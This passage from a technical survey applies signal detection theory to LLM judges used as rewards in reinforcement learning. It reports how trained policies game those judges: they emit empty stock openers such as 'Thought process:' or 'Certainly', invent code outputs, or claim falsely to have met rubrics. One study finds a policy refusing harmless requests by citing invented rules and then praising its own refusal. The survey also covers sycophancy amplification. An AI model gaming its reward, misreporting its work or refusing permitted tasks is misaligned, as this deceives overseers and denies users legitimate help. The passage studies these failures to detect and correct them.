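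Suppose a judge has an AUC of 0.86, like judges A and B. Now suppose that 1% of bad responses contain a phrase that gives them a higher score than any good response. The AUC drops only to 0.85. If half of the responses are good, the chance that best-of-$N$ picks a response with the phrase is $1 - 0.995^N$:

| Responses sampled ($N$) | Chance of picking the phrase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 8 | 4% |
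| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A developer who tested this judge with eight samples would see almost nothing wrong. With 1,000 samples, nearly every chosen response would be bad.

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500. For individual questions, they scored 1,000 responses, estimated each judge's ROC curve, and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On GSM8K as a whole, judges built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave equal accuracy with few samples, but their accuracy diverged as the number of samples grew.

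#### From selection to training

When the reward is a verdict and there is a KL penalty, the best possible policy approaches the output of rejection sampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. In that limit, it writes the responses that the starting model would have written, but only those that the judge accepts, so the same formula gives its accuracy. If half of the starting model's responses are good, training against judge A ends at 69% accuracy and training against judge B at 86%, although the two judges discriminate equally well.

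This seems to contradict "rate, not fate", the claim that either judge should eventually bring the policy to 100%. The two theories make different assumptions about the judge's errors. Rad and colleagues draw a new random error each time the judge scores a response, so a bad response gets less reward than a good one on average, and training steers the policy away from it. Dorner and colleagues assume that the judge always gives the same response the same score, so a bad response that the judge accepts gets as much reward as a good one every time, and training doesn't discourage it. A judge that scores a response without reasoning first fits this second assumption. A judge that reasons first falls somewhere between the two, because part of its error changes each time it scores the same response.

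If the reward is the probability or the log-odds, a higher score always brings a higher reward, even among responses that a verdict would reward equally. As the penalty shrinks, the best policy therefore concentrates on the highest scores, and the slope of the ROC curve near zero false alarms matters even more than it does when the reward is a verdict.

Hou's experiments include both kinds of error. Hou used the same faulty checkers to train a policy and to pick the best of 32 responses from the untrained model. The table gives the share of the gain from a perfect checker that each kept:

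| Checker | Training, two runs | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 91% and 106% | 57% |
| Accepts any answer in the right format | 30% and 16% | About 1% |

Random flips did no measurable harm to training. Hou argues that training averages the noise over many responses, while selection depends on a single top score. Flips shrink the average gap between right and wrong answers without shrinking the standard deviation in proportion, so normalization doesn't cancel their main effect exactly, although Hou argues that it does. By Rad and colleagues' formula, learning should have started about 28% slower, and two short runs can't rule out a slowdown of that size.

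The format checker makes the same errors every time, because it accepts any wrong answer in the right format. Before training, it accepted all the right answers and about 93% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.07. The policy soon put 97% of its answers in the right format, and the checker could then distinguish almost none of the wrong answers from the right ones. Dorner and colleagues' formula puts the limit at roughly 19% accuracy, up from 18%. The two runs reached 26.0% and 22.5%, so the formula's limit was too low, but both were far below the 44.4% that the policy reached with the exact checker.

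Fixed errors near the top of the scale are hard to find with a small test set. If 1% of bad responses share a flaw that leads the judge to score them very highly, a sample of 100 bad responses has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An auditor needs about 300 bad responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor can find these errors more easily by scoring many responses and hand-labeling the ones with the highest yes-probabilities.

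## How policies exploit a judge's readiness to say yes

Take a judge with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Suppose that a certain opening phrase makes this judge readier to say yes, raising $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ by 1.4 each:

| Responses | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| With the phrase | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.56 | −1.66 | 0.18 |

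The phrase moves only the criterion, yet J falls by two thirds. The phrase raises a wrong answer's chance of a yes by 0.51 but a right answer's by only 0.14, because the judge already accepted most right answers.

Suppose half of the policy's answers are right and very few contain the phrase. Adding the phrase then raises the expected verdict by 0.33 on average, and being right instead of wrong raises it by 0.55, so training reinforces both. Once every response contains the phrase, the mean reward has risen from 0.575 to 0.90, even if no answer has improved, and being right raises the expected verdict by only 0.18. If the judge's errors are independent, it now accepts all eight responses in 43% of groups, up from about 1%, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

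If the reward were the judge's log-odds, a phrase that raised every response's log-odds by the same amount would still become more common. But once all eight responses contained the phrase, the reward gap between right and wrong answers would return to its original size.

The harm is greater when the phrase replaces the answer. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers 85% of the time, incorrect answers 30% of the time, and the phrase alone 60% of the time. A policy that attempts the problem and is right with probability $g$ gets an average reward of $0.85g + 0.30(1-g)$. This is less than 0.60 when $g$ is below about 0.55, so on problems that hard the policy gets more reward by not answering.

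### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi sort a checker's errors by whether the policy can influence them. An error is random if it depends on nothing about the prompt or response except whether the response is good. For example, flipping a random 10% of verdicts produces random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as format, language or a keyword. A systematic false alarm is exploitable if the policy can produce the property that triggers it (the trigger) often enough for training to reinforce that property.

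The "rate, not fate" argument applies to random errors because their rate stays the same throughout training. The rate of a systematic error can change a lot even if the judge stays the same, because the policy changes what it writes.

The distinction comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker to which they added one error at a time. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of such sums and the untrained OLMo3-7B 16.2%, at the sampling temperature used in training. After 500 steps, they had reached:

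| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
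| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic misses did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, though more slowly.

With the keyword "Certainly", Qwen put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct reasoning. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stalled. With "python", the model wrote code that was never run and made up its output. Training reinforced this until the model could no longer do the sums.

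When a response contains the trigger, this checker's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1. J is then zero and $d'$ is undefined, so we can't tell from the rates whether the checker's criterion is extremely lenient or it has completely lost the ability to discriminate.

### Which triggers do damage

To find out why some triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one run each. For each trigger they recorded how often the untrained model used it and its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an error-free checker, so it is positive if those responses tend to be right more often than the others. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

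| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common triggers that appeared alongside wrong answers caused collapse. Triggers that appeared alongside right answers caused a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because the policy learned them along with good arithmetic. Rare triggers that appeared alongside wrong answers mostly faded and did no harm.

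Gupta and Joshi summarize this as damage that follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues don't state this relationship, and their examples don't fit it well. The products for "let me verify" and "add the first" have opposite signs but similar magnitudes, about 0.01, and the trigger with the positive product did more damage.

How often the model writes "python" before training matters. A policy that started from an instruction-tuned model that never wrote it learned as if the checker had no flaw. The trigger's reliability matters too. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. When it worked half the time, neither model exploited it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but the conditional advantage depends on the true reward and doesn't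 change with how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that an honest policy can eventually solve about 90% of these sums, which earns more reward than a trigger that works half the time.

A checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the policy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse policies.

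### Collapse onto a stock opener

The same kind of collapse happens with real judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, which compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to stock openers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs ended up as "Thought Process:".

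The researchers then gave a dozen judges ten such empty responses. On questions from many subjects, "Thought process:" alone got a yes from Qwen2.5-72B 67% of the time but from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B only 12%, so a larger judge is not always safer. The rate was 29% for GPT-4o and less than 1% for Claude 4.

These figures are false-alarm rates, because an empty response is never correct. Zhao and colleagues give no hit rate for correct answers that begin with the same opener. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 99% of those, the opener might mainly have shifted the judge's criterion, but if it accepted 67%, the same rate as for empty responses, the opener would have destroyed the judge's discrimination. The added-feature test would distinguish these two cases.

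A policy won't always find a flaw in its judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Li in which only five of ten training runs on competition maths collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

### Predicting which false alarm a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which loopholes a policy would find. They studied 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response, none of which contains a solution. For each kind, they measured how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates together and by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of false rewards per step, which they call exposure. If 4% of responses follow a pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time, exposure is about 3.1. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an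 exposure of only about 0.7 if 0.3% of responses follow it.

These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the policy exploited none of them in 300 steps of ordinary training. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, in varying amounts. They then did 33 training runs with planted patterns, using seven judges, and three control runs without them.

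The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-alarm rate in only six. In six further runs, the team planted just two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with either a higher false-alarm rate or a higher frequency. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

One verifier was more accurate on an ordinary test than the model it was built from (0.979 compared with 0.933), but policies exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one. The verifier accepted a response consisting of a single bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. Both judges discriminated well between ordinary right and wrong answers, and the weakness was confined to responses that an ordinary test set doesn't contain. None of these responses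 can be right, so there is again no hit rate from which to tell whether the criterion moved.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of early responses to hard problems and about 64% of those to easy ones. Measured against those group averages, a pattern that the judge accepts 40% of the time gains on hard problems and loses on easy ones. A revised score includes this comparison:

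$$\hat p\,\frac{F_t - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of responses that follow the pattern, $F_t$ is how often the judge accepts them, and $q_0$ is how often it accepts the starting policy's responses overall. The score is a true product of frequency and reward advantage, unlike the relationship in Egashira and colleagues' runs. It separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-alarm rate alone.

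In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first one to spread. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, the group's average reward approached that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could become more common.

Lyu and colleagues used one small policy and planted the behaviour themselves, so their thresholds may not apply elsewhere. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 succeeded in their main runs. By the same count, OLMo's "let me verify" would have earned more than ten false rewards per step at the start, yet it faded. This may be because the phrase is a small part of a long response, so much of the reward goes to the other tokens, whereas Lyu and colleagues' patterns make up the whole response.

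### Biases added on purpose

The clearest evidence on a moved criterion comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria. They then added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the response. The bonus doesn't depend on quality, so it moves the criterion by construction. The table gives the step at which exploitation became visible:

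| Feature with a bonus | Instruction-following task | Health task |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| A fixed output format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy never exploited two of the eight biases, perhaps because it rarely wrote blessings in the instruction-following task or used the required format in the health task. Of the other six, it most quickly exploited those whose feature appeared about as often in good responses as in bad ones early in training. Self-praise, which was more common in bad responses, took the longest to exploit. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that policies learn triggers more readily when the triggers are correlated with success, though the comparison rests on only six runs.

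Training with a bonus for self-praise left the policy worse than before training. On HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations graded by rubric, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. The bonus cancels when every response in a group contains self-praise, but while only some do, a bonus of 0.5 can easily outweigh the differences in quality. The self-praise may also have displaced useful content, but the study doesn't separate these causes.

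### The judge or the rubric?

When a policy's rubric score rises while its answers get worse, the judge may be crediting criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may measure the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

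At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

| Training judge | Medical, share of new credits that were wrong | Science, share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

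A rising share of wrong credits doesn't prove that the weak judge became more lenient. As the policy runs out of real improvements, errors will make up a larger share of its new credits even if the judge's $H$ and $F$ stay the same. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which is better evidence of growing leniency.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks the same kind of gap, argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make the curves diverge. This is true of a bias that adds a constant to the score. For yes/no verdicts, the judge's mean yes-rate exceeds the true share of good responses $g$ by

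$$gH + (1-g)F - g = F - g(1-J)$$

With fixed $H$ and $F$, this gap shrinks as responses improve and stays the same if they don't. So if the gap widens while true quality is steady, $H$ or $F$ has risen. Mahmoud and colleagues report results that fit this pattern, if we accept the panel's judgments as the truth. However, they don't publish hit and false-alarm rates over training, so we can't tell whether the judge's criterion moved or its discrimination got worse.

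The errors look more like poor discrimination. The weak judge often marked a multi-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only some of its parts, or accepted a claim that the response only implied. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

A policy can also earn false credit through what it says about its own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of groups. This resembles the saturation in the opening-phrase example, although some of these responses may have deserved full credit. In the restaurant study described earlier, by contrast, a claim to have checked the work made judges stricter, perhaps because they also had the review that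 revealed the error.

#### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric separately, using the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel judges preferred this policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

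The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that required the response to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% on criteria about correctness or things to avoid. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell slightly. A judge with a perfect $d'$ on every criterion would still reward a long answer that listed the required facts among false ones.

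*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by holding the judge fixed. On the same medical responses, one judge's scores rose on criteria about coverage and fell on criteria written by physicians, so whether the policy seemed to improve depended on the criteria. But the judge's own errors also grew, so fixing the rubric alone would probably not have been enough. The share of physicians' criteria on which a judge from the training judge's family passed responses that a different judge failed rose from about a quarter to nearly half after training.

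### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, as we might expect. They used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" standard and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its marks from 0 to 9, with or without reasoning. They then trained policies with each Qwen3 model as the judge. The reward was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each.

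Policies exploited every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's scores rose to nearly 9, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. A larger training judge only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read 100 responses from the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay about good habits, by citing rules it had invented, and then praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave these refusals high marks, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe the problem. GPT-4.1, a different judge, preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Policies trained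 from two other models did not do as well there.

A static test of agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses would not have predicted any of this. Agreement was 0.88 for the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A second 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning, scored 0.85, and policies exploited it in the usual way, and the gold judge's marks fell.

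The study's only truth labels are the gold judge's marks, so it can't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The refusals are plainly bad, yet both judges scored them near the top of the scale, so the problem isn't limited to the training judge. We don't know whether self-praise would raise the marks of good responses just as much.

### False alarms that did not grow

A checker can make many systematic errors without the policy learning to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python tasks using two different rewards. One came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other came from a separate set of roughly 100 tests per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward.

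The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks scored with the larger test sets, the policies trained with the strong tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained with the weak tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of false alarms reached its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. Two other models gave similar results.

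The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to find new ones. One likely reason is that these false alarms have no common trigger. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas a stock opener works on thousands of prompts. The policy was also small and the training fairly short, and Zhang makes no claims about larger policies or longer training.

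The problem here is lost discrimination on particular programs, because the test suite fails to check some inputs. It has no readiness to say yes that a phrase could increase. However, Zhang's audit confirmed only about half of the 2,821 false alarms in the main experiment as wrong programs. Many of the others may reflect faults in the larger test sets.

### How training amplifies agreement with users

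Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false, and it often increases when developers train a model on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this increase to the reward. If people comparing two responses favour the one that agrees with the user, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreeing responses higher, and optimizing that reward makes the trained model more likely to agree.

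Their analysis starts from the best possible policy when training includes a KL penalty. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. It then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$. When $\beta$ is small, training changes that probability by approximately

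$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ is the mean reward for responses that agree with the user, and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ is the mean for those that correct the user. Agreement therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is higher, and it grows fastest when the starting model already agrees fairly often. If agreeing adds a fixed bonus to the reward and $\beta$ times that bonus is 1, then under the full formula a 30% rate of agreement rises to 54%, but a 1% rate rises only to 2.7%.

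When optimization is strong, the average reward can mislead because a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh a lower average. The top of the ROC curve matters so much in a long training run for the same reason. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards favouring agreement were common, and that this tilt predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

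Their rewards come from comparisons, but a yes/no judge could have the same bias, and pooled tests would misdiagnose it. Suppose a neutral judge has a $d'$ of 1.5 and then gains a preference for agreement that adds one standard deviation to the evidence for every response that agrees with the user. When the user is right, the good responses agree. When the user is wrong, the bad ones do:

| Prompts | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
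|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 0.96 | 0.23 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| User is wrong | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.87 | 0.41 | 1.33 | −0.45 |

When the user is wrong, the judge can barely distinguish a correction from flattery, even though the last row suggests a lenient criterion and nearly normal discrimination. A stricter cut-off would not fix this. The auditor needs to test prompts that contain false beliefs separately.

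A habit can also spread without any preference for it in the original judgments. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that, on some prompts, its better responses tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses differed in little else, it ranked the one without the word higher 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the response with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning on that reward raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

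In this case, the reward model had learned a response bias from accurate rankings. But when Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models without that bias to pick the best of several responses, the word still became more common, because it came with better answers. When they removed the link between the word and quality, it stopped spreading. The spread of a phrase during training is therefore weak evidence that the judge favours it.

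## Checking and correcting the judge during training

The mean reward is the easiest number to watch during training, but it can't show on its own whether the policy is improving. Suppose the reward is a verdict. The judge starts with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and half of the policy's responses are good. The mean yes-rate, $gH + (1-g)F$, is then 0.50. Some time later it has risen to 0.65. At least three different changes could have caused this:

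| | Good responses | $H$ | $F$ | Mean yes-rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0 |
| The policy improved | 75% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.68 | 0 |
| The judge became more lenient | 50% | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.71 | −0.55 |
| Errors became more convincing | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 | −0.42 |

The reward can rise faster when training goes wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key containing only the model's own wrong answers. The average reward was 149% higher than with a correct key, because the model already tended to give those answers, but its final accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9 points lower.

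### Estimating the share of good responses

If we know $H$ and $F$, we can solve the equation for the share of good responses. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. With $q$ as the mean yes-rate:

$$\hat g = \frac{q - F}{H - F}$$

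With the starting rates, the estimated share of good responses is $(0.65 - 0.20)/(0.80 - 0.20) = 0.75$ in all three cases, which is correct only if the policy has improved. With up-to-date rates, the estimate is $0.27/0.54$ for the lenient judge and $0.15/0.30$ for the convincing errors, both of which equal the correct share of 0.50.

If $H_0$ and $F_0$ are the old rates and $H$ and $F$ the current ones, the error is:

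$$\hat g - g = \frac{g(H - H_0) + (1-g)(F - F_0)}{H_0 - F_0}$$

The denominator is the old Youden's J, so the same drift causes twice as much error in the estimate when J is 0.30 as when it is 0.60.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem for people who measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them to compare two models. The same problem arises when comparing two stages of one policy. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing error rates on these questions could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates was less accurate than not correcting. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and not sharing the rates if the two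 values clearly differ. Similar values are necessary for sharing the rates, but they don't prove that sharing is safe.

The formula also gives an impossible negative value for $\hat g$ whenever the mean yes-rate is below $F$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of customer-facing agents. The judge reported none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction could recover them from a count of zero.

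Even with current rates, the estimate is imprecise. Suppose the auditor measures $H$ and $F$ on 100 good and 100 bad responses, and the judge then says yes to 65% of 1,000 others. The estimate of 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, most of which comes from the uncertainty in $H$ and $F$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing the two error rates as well as the data each time it recomputes the estimate.

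An auditor who labels a random sample from the current policy has a simpler option. The share of good responses in that sample is already an unbiased estimate, and the judge's verdicts can make it more precise. Fiedler tests a method called PPI++, which computes

$$\hat g = \bar y + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of good responses in the labelled sample, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's yes-rate on all responses and on the labelled ones. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If 50% of the labelled responses are good and the judge says yes to 65% of them and 66% of the whole batch, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 gives an estimate of 50.6%. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true value about 95% of the time, even for poor judges.

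### A monitoring routine

The auditor has to label outputs from the current policy, so a new sample is needed at regular intervals. In the rubric experiments with added biases, the fastest exploitation became visible at step 68, so checking every 25 to 50 steps is reasonable for similar runs.

A sample of 100 good and 100 bad responses can detect big changes. In the opening example, the lenient judge's fall in $c$ is nearly four times its standard error, and the fall in $d'$ from convincing errors is about three times its standard error. Detecting a fall of 0.3 in $d'$ takes about 800 of each, as calculated earlier. The sample should contain several responses per prompt, and the auditor should resample whole prompts to compute the uncertainty.

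Labeling responses takes almost no extra work if some training prompts have an answer key. Egashira and colleagues computed the checker's error rates from all 256 responses at every training step, and used each problem only once so that repeated problems couldn't distort the rates. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked every response against the key without using the result as a reward. For tasks with no key, a developer could mix in some prompts that have one, though the judge may make different errors on those prompts.

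At each check, the auditor should:

1. Compute the share of good responses, $H$, $F$, $d'$ and $c$, keeping $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ as separate numbers.
2. Compare the mean yes-probability with the share of good responses, and compute the calibration error.
3. Compute the AUC within prompts and count the groups in which every response got the same reward.
4. Compute $F$ separately for responses with and without each suspect feature, such as a stock opener, unusual length or a claim to have checked the work. Record how common each feature is.
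5. Label some of the responses with the highest yes-probabilities by hand, keeping them out of the random sample.
6. Score a fixed set of old responses again.

The fourth step can reveal exploitation that is not visible in the overall rates. For example, the opening phrase from the previous section raised a judge's false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.81. If 2% of bad responses contain the phrase, the overall $F$ is 0.31. If 60% contain it, the overall $F$ is 0.61, even though the rates with and without the phrase are unchanged. An auditor who saw only the overall rate would know that the judge was accepting more bad responses but not why.

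The results usually point to a particular fault:

| Change since the last check | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| More good responses, with $H$, $F$ and AUC within prompts steady | The policy has improved |
| $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ both up by similar amounts, $d'$ steady | The judge is readier to say yes to the new responses |
| $z(F)$ up, $z(H)$ steady | Errors have become harder to detect |
| $z(H)$ down, $z(F)$ steady | The judge rejects a new kind of good response |
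| Overall $F$ up, but steady among responses with a feature and among those without it | The policy is using a feature that the judge favours |
| AUC steady, mean yes-probability moving away from the share of good responses | The calibration is out of date |
| Pooled AUC steady, AUC within prompts down | The judge is mostly recognizing easy prompts |
| Different scores for the fixed old responses | Someone has changed the judge's prompt, software or model |

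An apparent rise in $F$ may also come from labelling errors, because as a policy improves, correct responses can make up a larger share of those labelled incorrect. Rechecking some of the false alarms is worthwhile before attributing the rise to the judge.

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, the judge's problem was calibration. It was overconfident, but its false-alarm rate stayed level throughout training. Longer wrong answers got lower rewards (a correlation of −0.48), and the policy's answers did not get longer. Together, these measurements showed no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge by triggering false alarms.

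### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe a checker in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. They propose a reporting protocol with six parts:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its identity, version and settings, how it extracts answers and how many it can handle, whether it judges whole responses or parts, its output limit, and the separate grader used for the final evaluation |
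| Checker errors | False-alarm and miss rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; separate tests of false alarms and misses; attacks on model judges; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, success in one attempt and in several, and the variation between runs |
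| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, a check for leaked test questions, and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without labels | The accuracy of the reward itself against true answers |
| Data and release | Audited reference answers, filtering of any training examples copied from another model, and the published verdicts and code |

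The protocol also warns against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, as a sign of healthy training.

Some of these items address specific weaknesses in the research. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards. Success within several attempts matters because Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong labels can raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems the model can ever solve.

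The protocol has some gaps when the reward is a yes-probability. It lets researchers report J alone, which can't separate leniency from poor discrimination, so they should report both rates. It also doesn't require checks of calibration or of ranking within prompts. Researchers who measure only at the start and end of training can also miss a fault that appears in between.

### Remedies

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false alarms during a training run, each on one task or a few models. Most remedies have worked against one kind of error, so the auditor needs to identify the judge's error before choosing a remedy.

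#### Moving the threshold or recalibrating

If the judge has become more lenient toward all the new responses, a stricter threshold corrects its verdicts. In the opening example, raising the threshold by 0.55 standard deviations returns the lenient judge to a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

Raising the threshold doesn't work when errors have become more convincing. Lowering the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.50 to 0.20 this way also lowers its hit rate from 0.80 to 0.50. J stays at 0.30, so the judge is no better at separating good from bad responses. Changing the threshold also can't remove a bonus that only some responses get.

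If the reward is the probability, the equivalent of a new threshold is a new Platt fit. Agnihotri and Kapoor's refit on 100 labelled programs, described earlier, beat the old fit in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. A similar refit on graduate-level science lowered the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.075. Agnihotri and Kapoor also suggest refitting for hard maths problems but haven't yet trained a policy that way. Like a new threshold, a new fit changes the scale of the reward, so the mean rewards before and after it are not comparable.

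#### Subtracting a baseline score

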